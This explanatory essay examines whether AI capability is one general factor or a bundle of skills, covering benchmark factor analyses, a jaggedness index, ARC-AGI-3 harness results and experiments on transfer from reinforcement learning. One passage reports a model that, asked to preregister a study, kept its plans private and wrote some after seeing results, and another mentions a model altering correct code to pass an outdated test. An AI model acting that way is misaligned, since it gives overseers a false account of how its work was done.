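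In these results, the best models of August 2026 were ahead of every group of people in scientific knowledge, although those tests mainly measure knowledge of facts from a whole field. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, skilled people from other fields scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best model scored about 95%. In agentic tasks, the best models were about level with skilled generalists. In abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of average people but behind experts.

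These results depend heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of test-taker and benchmark pairs had a score, and a typical test-taker had about six scores. Six scores only loosely constrain estimates of four abilities, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of axes.

The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and a committee to be at least as good as its members. They also assumed that each new release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, was likely to improve on the previous one, by more if more time had passed. The runs agreed on the axes only after both assumptions were added. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some groups of people differently, and in those four the best models were still below average people on abstract puzzles.

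The program predicted unseen scores far better with four abilities than with one. This supports the view that people and language models don't fit on a single scale. But the result can't show whether abilities rise together within either group, because the added assumptions already rank experts above generalists at everything and newer models usually above older ones.

### How far the scores narrow down the explanation

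The ranking claim is well supported for language models. One number predicts most of the differences between them on a benchmark that was not used to calculate it, and benchmark scores remain correlated among models of similar size or age. The claim doesn't extend to a mixed group of people and AI systems, and it is little help in choosing between the top few models.

The common-cause claim is undecided. The effects of instruction training are hard to reconcile with an extreme version of the deep world, in which developers can change only a single ability, and the strengths of Claude models are slight evidence against it too. But the unitary view doesn't require that version. A large general ability with smaller specific ones, as in Spearman's theory, would fit all of these results.

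The contingent world is harder to rule out, since a company that spends evenly on every skill could produce any amount of correlation between them. The best evidence against it may come from tests that no customer cares about. One of the 19 tests in Kearns's data is to pick the small change to the name of a band or film that would make it funny. Companies surely don't pay for progress on this, but scores on it were more closely related to model size than scores on any other test.

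However, this doesn't show that there is a single ability either. The internet contains jokes, sports reports and logic puzzles, and a larger network might simply learn more about each of them. The abilities would then be separate, even though one training process produced them all. An automated AI researcher that improved the process would improve many unrelated abilities at once, much as the unitary view predicts, but not abilities that the training data leave out.

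Epoch AI's analysis doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can cover in training. Even in the contingent world, AI could therefore keep improving broadly for years, but only while investment keeps growing. The companies are in the best position to find out which world they are in, since they know which skills they worked on for each model and could check whether the others also improved.

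## Uneven capability profiles of AI systems

The best language models can fail at tasks most people find easy. In late 2024, the top models answered about half of GPQA's PhD-level science questions correctly, but the same models struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In her 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner uses this contrast to explain what AI researchers mean by a jagged profile, in which the strengths and weaknesses are far from the human pattern.

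Whether jaggedness supports the bundle view depends on how researchers measure it and how the gaps change as models improve. It appears to support the view directly, since one would expect a single capacity that can handle PhD-level science to be able to count crossings too.

### The jagged frontier

The term "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published in 2023. They gave 758 management consultants realistic business tasks and let some of them use GPT-4, the leading language model of the time. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants who used it did much better than the others. The researchers also included a task that looked about as hard but that GPT-4 handled badly. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The frontier was the boundary between the two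 kinds of task, and the researchers called it jagged because a task's difficulty for people didn't show which side it was on.

GPT-4 is long out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that such results are not evidence of what the next model will be unable to do, and recommends repeating the test on every new model. The experiment is better evidence that people misjudge a machine's abilities when they go by what they find hard themselves.

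The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized the related phrase "jagged intelligence", which some writers use for a more local kind of unevenness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a nearly identical one, sometimes because of a small change in wording. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small network, which learned a patchy version of a simple skill while training on a harder one that depended on it.

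Unreliable performance within a domain is weak evidence about whether intelligence is one capacity, because both a single capacity and the separate skills in a bundle could be unreliable. Unevenness between whole domains is more relevant.

### An index of jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposed a way to measure this unevenness. For each task, they standardize the model's score against human scores, which gives a z-score, the model's distance from the human average in standard deviations. They limit z-scores to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one enormously superhuman result doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores:

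J = √( Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² / N ), added up over all N tasks,

where zᵢ is the z-score on task i and z̄ is the average of the z-scores. A model that is one standard deviation worse than people at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations better at everything.

Morris and colleagues worked through an example with two Gemini models and two tests. The tests were AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's visual puzzles.

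| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| AIME z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an index of (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro has an index of (2.29 − 0.47)/2, or 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tasks but much more on the puzzles, so its profile is smoother.

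Two tasks chosen to illustrate a method can't establish that Gemini models are getting smoother, and Morris and colleagues don't claim that they do. One reason for caution is that Gemini 3 Pro was already close to full marks in mathematics, so the puzzle score had far more room to rise. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47 rather than 0, because its z-scores would be 2.50 and 1.57.

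The index also depends on which people form the human baseline. The mathematics baseline comes from strong students who sit the competition, while the puzzle baseline comes from ordinary people. If Morris and colleagues had used ordinary adults for both, the models' mathematics z-scores would probably have reached the limit of 3, giving an index of 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

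Morris and colleagues acknowledge that jaggedness is a human-centred idea. No individual is equally good at everything, so they compare models with groups of people and call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the group's. If they had used language models as the baseline, people would have seemed jagged, with unusually strong performance on visual puzzles.

General capacity would not necessarily give an AI system a human-like profile of strengths and weaknesses. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and a great deal for basic perception. Vision and movement feel easy to us partly because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years. A machine with a single general capacity but without that evolutionary history could easily perform poorly at them.

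### Profiles across many abilities

Two tests are too few to describe a profile, so other researchers have tried to cover the whole range of mental abilities. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) based a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. That theory grew out of hierarchies like the one Carroll found in human test scores. They score an AI system on each broad ability and combine the results into a percentage. The separate scores show the system's profile, but the percentage alone does not, because a system at 50% could score 50% on every ability, or 100% on half of them and 0% on the rest.

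The ADeLe Team, which includes José Hernández-Orallo, instead starts by measuring what each question demands. In a *Nature* paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2026), the team defined 18 scales for demands such as attention, reasoning or knowledge of a particular science. A language model rates each question on the scales, following instructions written by experts. Researchers can then see at what level of each demand an AI system starts to fail.

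The ratings suggest that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to the ability it tests. The team compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with what the questions required. Nine of the benchmarks, including ones based on the SAT and on law school admission questions, scored 0% for validity, and the highest score was 40%. A capability profile based on benchmark names is therefore likely to be wrong.

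The scales help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. The team's method compares the model's profile with each question's demands. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method assigns a higher chance of success to the question it got right about 82% of the time, averaged across 15 models. The figure is about 80% for kinds of task the method had not seen. But the team also reports that the initial choice of scales isn't very important, as long as researchers fit a predictive model to real results. If a different set of abilities would predict about as well, the 18 scales are convenient descriptions and may not correspond to 18 separate things inside a language model.

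Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, applied a similar method to six systems from Google and OpenAI. They started with 18 abilities, dropped two on which their raters disagreed, and merged those that questions usually require together, leaving eight. They then estimated each system's level on each ability from its answers to about 19,500 questions. In their model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the system's level minus the question's demand for each ability, and a shortfall in one ability counts for more than a surplus in another, much as in Kovacs and Conway's account of human test scores.

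| Ability | Correct answers on questions that need it | Average estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning (about actions and objects) | 56.8% | 1.22 |
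| Object permanence (keeping track of unseen objects) | 45.8% | 0.29 |

All six systems had similarly shaped profiles. The highest and lowest of the eight ability averages differed by more than five units, while the systems' overall averages ranged only from about 2.6 to 3.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall average, mostly because of its planning and control scores. It scored 4.25 on action planning, compared with 2.37 for the next system. The systems differed much less in knowledge and language.

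The shared shape may come partly from the scales. Prunty and colleagues defined the levels separately for each ability and don't assume that level 4 for language is as demanding as level 4 for object permanence. If the experts set harsher standards for object permanence, every system would look weak at it. Raw scores range from 46% to 65% correct, a much narrower spread than the estimates. Researchers would have to give people the same questions to find out whether the profile is jagged in Morris and colleagues' sense, which Prunty and colleagues leave for later work.

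The differences in overall level also depend on the assumption that all systems share the same constant, which shifts every chance of success in the model. Without that assumption, raising all of a system's levels by one unit and lowering its constant by one unit would change none of the predictions. In tests on 20 simulated systems, the method recovered the shape of each profile well (r = 0.92), but it recovered the overall level only when the systems shared a constant (r = 0.98, compared with 0.12 otherwise). The assumption seems reasonable, but it was built into the simulation, so these tests can't show whether it holds for real systems.

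None of the OpenAI systems in the study was a flagship model, and two companies might produce systems with similar profiles simply because they train on similar text. Prunty and colleagues' result is compatible with the weak second dimension in Epoch AI's benchmark data, since planning could be part of that dimension.

### A perfect general factor with a jagged profile

Language models could have only one to three underlying capabilities and still be jagged, although the ADeLe Team considers it "inconsistent" to claim both. For example, suppose four models and a large sample of adults take three tests, each scored out of 100.

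| | Science questions | Programming | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 40 | 25 | 1.66 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 30 | 1.78 |
| Model C | 70 | 60 | 35 | 1.90 |
| Model D | 80 | 70 | 40 | 2.01 |
| Average adult | 30 | 30 | 80 | |
| Standard deviation among adults | 20 | 20 | 20 | |

From one model to the next, scores rise by 10 points in science, 10 in programming and 5 on the puzzles. Every pair of tests therefore correlates at exactly 1 across the models, and a single factor accounts for all the variance in scores. Yet Model D scores 2.5 standard deviations above the average adult in science and 2 below on the puzzles. The models' profiles also become more uneven as they improve, because their puzzle scores rise more slowly than their science and programming scores.

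Factor analysis can't detect this jaggedness because it first standardizes each test across the models. All of Model A's scores become −1.34 and all of Model D's become 1.34, so both profiles look flat. Standardizing removes each test's average score and the typical distance between models, and jaggedness depends on how those compare with human scores.

The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis misses any ability that all the models share or all of them lack. If no model could solve any visual puzzles, for example, the puzzles would add nothing to the differences between models. The analysis would still give one strong general factor, and it would not show that the models lacked an important ability.

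The models in the example could have a single capacity that affects puzzle scores half as much as it affects other scores. Raising it would raise every score, as the unitary view predicts. At the same rate of progress, the models would need eight more steps after Model D to match the average adult on puzzles, but only two to answer every science question correctly. A smooth profile wouldn't prove that there is one capacity either, since developers in Epoch AI's contingent world could also produce one.

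An uneven profile at one moment is therefore weak evidence for the bundle view. It does show that abilities that go together in people can be separate in machines, as in the September 2026 model with four abilities. The evidence would be stronger if a gap stayed open while everything else improved, or closed only when a developer worked on it.

### How quickly gaps have closed

The most dramatic example of a gap closing is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The non-profit ARC Prize runs it to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, following Chollet's definition of intelligence. People can solve all the games, but the best AI model scored about 0.5% when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026.

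Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Another harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

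The scores at different settings for how long the model reasons suggest why the two harnesses gave such different results.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra did much better when it reasoned more. When it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves, extra effort made almost no difference because it was already solving nearly everything. Some of what looked like a missing ability was probably the model losing its reasoning between moves, which doesn't happen to people when they play a game.

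Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects to treating 99.9% as the model's score and reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The standard figure of 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies. But it is still a very large improvement on 0.5%, and the model also contributed to the 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that ARC Prize does not regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

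Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra improved at the games because it became more capable in general or because the company trained it on similar games. A narrow system can close a gap on one benchmark. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that the company trained from scratch on only ARC puzzles. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test set, and training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general model, scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1, although the two results may not come from the same set of puzzles.

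Cognizant's network can only solve ARC-AGI puzzles, and it solved only about 17% of the harder ones in ARC-AGI-2. Its success means that scores on a benchmark of general learning can rise without a gain in general learning. The bundle view would predict that developers can close gaps one at a time like this, if each gap is as easy to close.

Other gaps have closed slowly. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested whether language models can judge the quality of software requirements, the written statements of what a program should do. Among Anthropic's models, median accuracy was 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, 0.68 for Sonnet 4.5, and 0.74 for Opus 4.7. Across companies, newer versions that did better on one measure often did worse on another. There is no human score for comparison, but progress was much slower than on ARC-AGI-3.

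### What the gaps look like in late 2026

In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who worked on the consultants experiment, called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a form of "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison 2025). He described them as superhuman in some areas, but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to know where they worked. In November 2026, he used the phrase again for Claude Fable 5.2 in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and judged that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there.

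Mollick found that the remaining gaps were no longer simple errors. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but dull, its second was a children's game about ringing bells, and it needed more feedback before it produced something good. In another test, it chose a question in entrepreneurship research, found the data and wrote a paper that Mollick thought was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to preregister the study, which means publicly fixing the methods in advance, but it kept its plans inside the project and wrote some after seeing earlier results.

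The model fixed each fault in the literature course in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't found any of them on its own. The model may be weak at judging its own work, or Mollick may have failed to say what he wanted, and he admits he can't always tell which. These are one user's impressions, with no comparison group. The education writer Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstrations convincing but could not afford to repeat them.

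Other accounts from the last weeks of 2026 describe similar contrasts. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his weekly newsletter, in the issue *AI #196*, that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The same issue calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. In *AI #197*, he writes that GPT-6.2 Astra gained intelligence but became less useful in many ways. If he is right, the gap between AI systems' best and worst skills may have grown, even while their weakest skills improved. But mathematical proofs and prose can't be measured on a common scale, and Mowshowitz is only one reader.

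### Whether jaggedness will last

Toner argues that AI capabilities could remain uneven for a long time. Her first reason is that developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Nobody can check a business strategy that way, because its results may take years to appear.

Toner's other reasons are about the circumstances of the work. A programmer can give a model an entire code base as text, but little of what a university grant manager needs to know is written down. A colleague of Toner's in that job has to deal with awkward web portals and out-of-date guidance, and needs to know whom to call when something goes wrong. People try to trick the AI used by armies and by companies on the open web, but not the AI used by scientists. Physical work is harder for AI than work on a computer, and even remote advice can depend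 on physical experience. Toner doubts that an AI could easily replace a senior chemist who helps by video call, because his advice depends on decades of building equipment by hand.

Even a perfectly general mind would perform unevenly in these circumstances. A brilliant new employee would struggle with the university's grants until she learned whom to call. If AI stays worse at such jobs, that won't tell us much about whether intelligence is one capacity. Toner's point about checking answers is more relevant, but it supports the bundle view only if training on tasks with checkable answers fails to improve performance on other tasks.

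The main argument for jaggedness being temporary is that AI systems will automate AI research and then fix their own weaknesses. Toner considers this the standard opposing view and allows that it may be right. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last but concede that a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever it lacked. The history of language models offers some support for the view that jaggedness is temporary, because many skills missing in one generation appeared in the next, as ARC-AGI-3 shows.

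An automated researcher could remove a weakness that persists only for lack of research. It would have more trouble with one caused by a lack of feedback. A business strategy, for example, takes years to succeed or fail no matter how fast the researcher thinks. But people learn to judge strategies from a modest number of examples, and a machine that learned as efficiently as a person could presumably do the same. Records of past strategies might also provide a great deal of feedback. The argument that this unevenness is temporary is therefore stronger if AI becomes an efficient general learner than if it has to improve one skill at a time.

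*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) suggests combining models so that one model's strengths make up for another's weaknesses. This should help where different companies' models have different strengths. It would help much less with weaknesses that all the models share, which are the larger ones if Prunty and colleagues are right that the models' capability profiles have a common shape.

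The dispute is also partly about definitions. AI could remain jagged even after surpassing people at every task, if it were much further ahead at some than at others. Morris and colleagues' index would not show this jaggedness, because with a limit of 3, any model more than three standard deviations above people at everything would have an index of 0. Toner says lasting jaggedness is compatible with AI eventually beating people at most or all things, and with great disruption before then. She is more interested in the order in which abilities arrive.

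For an intelligence explosion, the order in which an AI's abilities develop matters more than how even they are overall. Morris and colleagues suggest that spikes in programming and other research skills could be an early sign of AI improving itself, and might speed up research even if the model was still poor at coming up with new ideas. An AI with Fable 5.2's weaknesses might do much useful research while people decided which results were worth keeping.

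## Experiments on whether training one skill improves others

Researchers can directly test whether training a model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, makes it better at other tasks. They train one copy of the model, keep another without this training as a control, and give both the same tests, including some from domains left out of the training.

This design is cleaner than any trial of human brain training, because the two copies of the model start out identical and expectations about the result can't affect the control copy's scores. But if the training data contain questions like those in the held-out tests, gains from memorization will look like transfer. The control copy must also be able to take the tests. A raw language model, trained only to continue text, may fail because it doesn't answer in the required form, and almost any further training might fix that.

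There are two common ways to train a model further. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely.

### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a raw model with 14 billion parameters. They gave one copy reinforcement learning on about 47,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. They trained another copy to imitate a stronger model's reasoning on mathematics problems. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

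| Test | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

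Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every score in the table, while imitation raised some and sharply lowered others. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 openly available models, although those models also differed in many other ways.

The large gain in planning is probably not transfer from mathematics. A third copy, trained to imitate short solutions without long reasoning, scored only 16.0% on AIME 2024 but 69.3% on ACPBench. The untrained model had probably been failing to answer in the expected form. Huan and colleagues report that the average relative gain on other reasoning tests was about 80% of the average relative gain in mathematics. Without ACPBench, their scores give only about 15%.

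Gains averaged 9.5 percentage points on the other three reasoning tests, compared with 26 in mathematics. The training did transfer, but mostly to science and programming, and very little to medicine or following instructions.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more negative conclusion. They compared 18 openly available models, all trained by reinforcement learning, with the models their developers had started from. On average, the trained models gained 2.87 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 elsewhere. But eight of the 18 got worse even in their own domains, so they had no gains to spread. The results were also erratic, with one family of programming models losing 23 points outside its domain at one size and gaining 24 at a larger size.

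Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained three copies of a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and also improved at programming, but it got worse on questions about medicine, law and finance, so its overall score outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points. The copy trained on programming also got worse on these knowledge questions. The copy trained on the knowledge questions got worse at them but better at mathematics. That gain is hard to call transfer, because the training failed to teach the intended skill.

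The two papers started with different models, which might explain much of their disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a raw model, while Hu and colleagues used a small model that had already learned to reason step by step from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. If mathematics training largely teaches models to work through a problem before answering, a raw model would improve in many subjects, and a model that already did so would improve much less.

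Hu and colleagues have a little evidence for this explanation. They repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had not learned from a reasoning model in this way, and it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. That model was also twice as large, so its size could have affected the result. They also found that the gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere grew during training, then levelled off. A model may be able to make the broad part of the gain only once.

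### Training on software

Computers can check answers in programming, as they can in mathematics. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to fix bugs recorded on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The reward measured how closely the text of the model's fix matched the fix that the human developers had accepted. The researchers excluded every code project used in SWE-bench, their main test of bug fixing, to keep test material out of this training.

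The trained model improved on five kinds of task outside bug fixing, while a copy that learned by imitation got worse at them on average. Three of the five also involve code, so improvement on them is near transfer, but mathematics and general language understanding are more distant. The control copy had already learned to follow instructions, so answer format is less likely to explain the improvement than in Huan and colleagues' experiment. But it was not a reasoning model, so this could again be the gain that a model makes only once.

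In the newest experiment on near transfer (*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, 2026), Mehta, Ritchie and Chen started with a much stronger model. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The reward was the fraction of hidden checks the model's work passed, or zero if the work broke anything that had worked before.

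| Benchmark | How it differs from the training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same kind of task | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Larger features to build | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same kind of task, different harness | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Harder and longer tasks | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Whole systems built over hours, different harness | 5.0% | 25.0% |

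Mehta and colleagues took more care over contamination than most. They found no overlap between their training tasks and the benchmarks, and they had collected the training data before DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4 and SWE-Marathon were released. The improvement across those three benchmarks combined was statistically significant (p = 0.004). The individual results are less certain. On SWE-Marathon, the score rose from one task to five out of 20, and the earlier score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes from another organisation's runs. All three researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

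The model's failures before training suggest why the gains spread across so many benchmarks. On DeepSWE, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one case, it built nearly everything on a list of 20 requirements but failed the task because it put two functions in the wrong place. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and that training taught it to finish its work.

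A small improvement of this kind can raise scores a lot. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task 36% of the time. If it becomes a little more careful and meets each requirement 98% of the time, it completes the task 67% of the time. Care matters in any task with many requirements, so it could be a bottleneck, much like the executive processes in Kovacs and Conway's theory of human test scores.

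### Training on office work

If carefulness is what transfers, it should improve programming even when the training has nothing to do with programming. In an earlier Surge AI experiment, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3% (*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, 2026).

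The trained model solved 77 programming tasks that the original had failed. Its net gain was about 42 tasks out of 731, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. Luck on individual tasks is very unlikely to explain a split of 77 to 35, but there was only one training run, and another might have turned out differently.

On software tasks, the trained model also included a formal test of the code in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5% before training, and added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. Ritchie and colleagues found that the original model made similar mistakes in both domains. While planning a student's courses, it noted that every course had to be at second-year level, then broke the rule while fixing an overloaded semester. In a programming task, it wrote correct code and then changed it to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model kept to the original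 requirement both times. Ritchie and colleagues looked for such patterns only in tasks that the trained model had newly solved, so the examples illustrate the gains but don't show how common the patterns are.

Office work and programming cover different subjects, but both require a model to use tools over dozens of steps while keeping track of what the user asked for. It would be more surprising if training on office work improved a model's answers to chemistry questions, which need no tools and few steps.

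Other explanations are possible. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and may have picked up good general habits from them. The companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), reports gains on five outside tests but acknowledges that the training explicitly shaped the model's effort, which could partly explain why it became more likely to attempt and finish tasks. Ritchie and colleagues also did not compare the model with one trained on programming using the same budget. Kimi K2.7 Code gained 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro from 1,700 programming tasks, slightly less than Qwen gained from office work, but Qwen started from a far lower score and probably had more faults that were easy to fix.

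*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports broad transfer of a different skill. Its developers trained models to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, for example what a terminal will print after a command. Training on terminals alone raised scores by 14.2 points for terminals, 11.5 for software projects, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for another kind of tool use. The gains appeared within the first ten steps of training. The developers think the model learned general facts about how environments behave. It could instead have learned mainly what kind of prediction the graders scored highly, which would explain why the gains appeared so early.

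### Training that fails to spread or does harm

Transfer is weaker in most experiments that train on one narrow environment and test on several others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents improved a great deal in the environment they trained in but only modestly in the others, and the size of those modest gains depended heavily on the test environment. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports some improvement in unseen domains after training on small games and calls its results preliminary.

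Some training makes models worse at other tasks. *Gym-V* (2026), a study of visual tasks, compared training on six categories of puzzle and found that training on a broad set of tasks improved performance on others, while training on a narrow set could reduce it. In games with many turns, most of the improvement was limited to the trained game, and training on a game about crossing a frozen lake lowered the score on the number puzzle 2048 by 2.7 points. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports similarly uneven effects among six social tasks. Practice at job interviews improved performance on four of the other tasks, while practice at arranging calendars caused large drops in two.

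These results count against the strongest form of the unitary view, since a great deal depends on which task a researcher trains first.

The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) links the strong transfer among mathematics, programming and science to their heavy presence in the text models are first trained on. Abstract logic is rarer in that text, and training on it brings minimal benefit to other domains. If this is right, reinforcement learning mostly improves how reliably a model uses what it already knows, so its benefits could spread widely among familiar subjects but do little for unfamiliar ones.

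### Broad text and purchased data

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word of an enormous quantity of text. Training on this single objective improved many skills at once, but that doesn't show that learning one skill improves others, because the text covers nearly every domain, including law, medicine, programming and cooking. Learning law may have done nothing to improve a model's programming.

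Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that progress got harder once developers had used nearly all the open text on the web. To make a model handle a particular niche in healthcare or finance, researchers may now have to find or generate data for that niche, then clean it and remove duplicates. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng points out that people generalise far more widely from much less text and practice.

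A company would buy data for each domain even if skills transferred quite well, so this pattern doesn't establish that we are in Epoch AI's contingent world, where developers pay for every ability separately. Suppose a million dollars' worth of data raises a model's score by 10 points in the domain it covers and by 3 points in every other domain. A company that wants better legal answers would still gain more from legal data than from mathematics data.

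If a company spends a million dollars on training data for each of ten domains, every domain gains 37 points: 10 from its own data and 3 from each of the other nine. Without transfer, each would gain only 10. The company would buy the same data either way, so its spending rules out only transfer that is nearly as good as direct training.

What the companies buy is more informative. Neither a model nor a clever person can work out a hospital's billing codes from general principles, so buying facts is almost no evidence about transfer. Buying practice at using websites is better evidence that transfer is weak, because a person who has used a few websites can usually manage a new one. Even then, a company might buy practice because simulated websites cost very little to build, which leaves it no reason to wait for a general improvement that would make the practice unnecessary.

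A better test would be whether strong models need fewer examples than weak ones to reach the same standard in an unfamiliar domain, as they should if models are gaining a general capacity to learn. The few hundred office tasks in Ritchie and colleagues' experiment are a small number by the standards of this field, but a fair test would give the same tasks to several generations of models, in a domain absent from all of their pretraining data.

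### How unevenness arises in small models

Nobody can list everything in a large model's training data, so it is hard to say why the model fails at a particular task. Researchers control all the data when they train a small model from scratch. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small model to solve the 15 puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He generated a million random starting boards, solved each with a standard algorithm, and wrote each board and its moves as a string of symbols. The model learned to predict the next symbol, as language models do in pretraining.

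The model solved 99.9% of the new random boards that Bhatia gave it. Memorization can't explain this, since there are more than ten trillion possible boards. But the model failed on a board that was one move from being solved, and on one that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none this easy. Yet every solution in the training data passes through a board one move from the finish, and the model had learned to make that last move. It failed when an easy board was given as the starting position, so what it had learned was tied to how the problem was presented.

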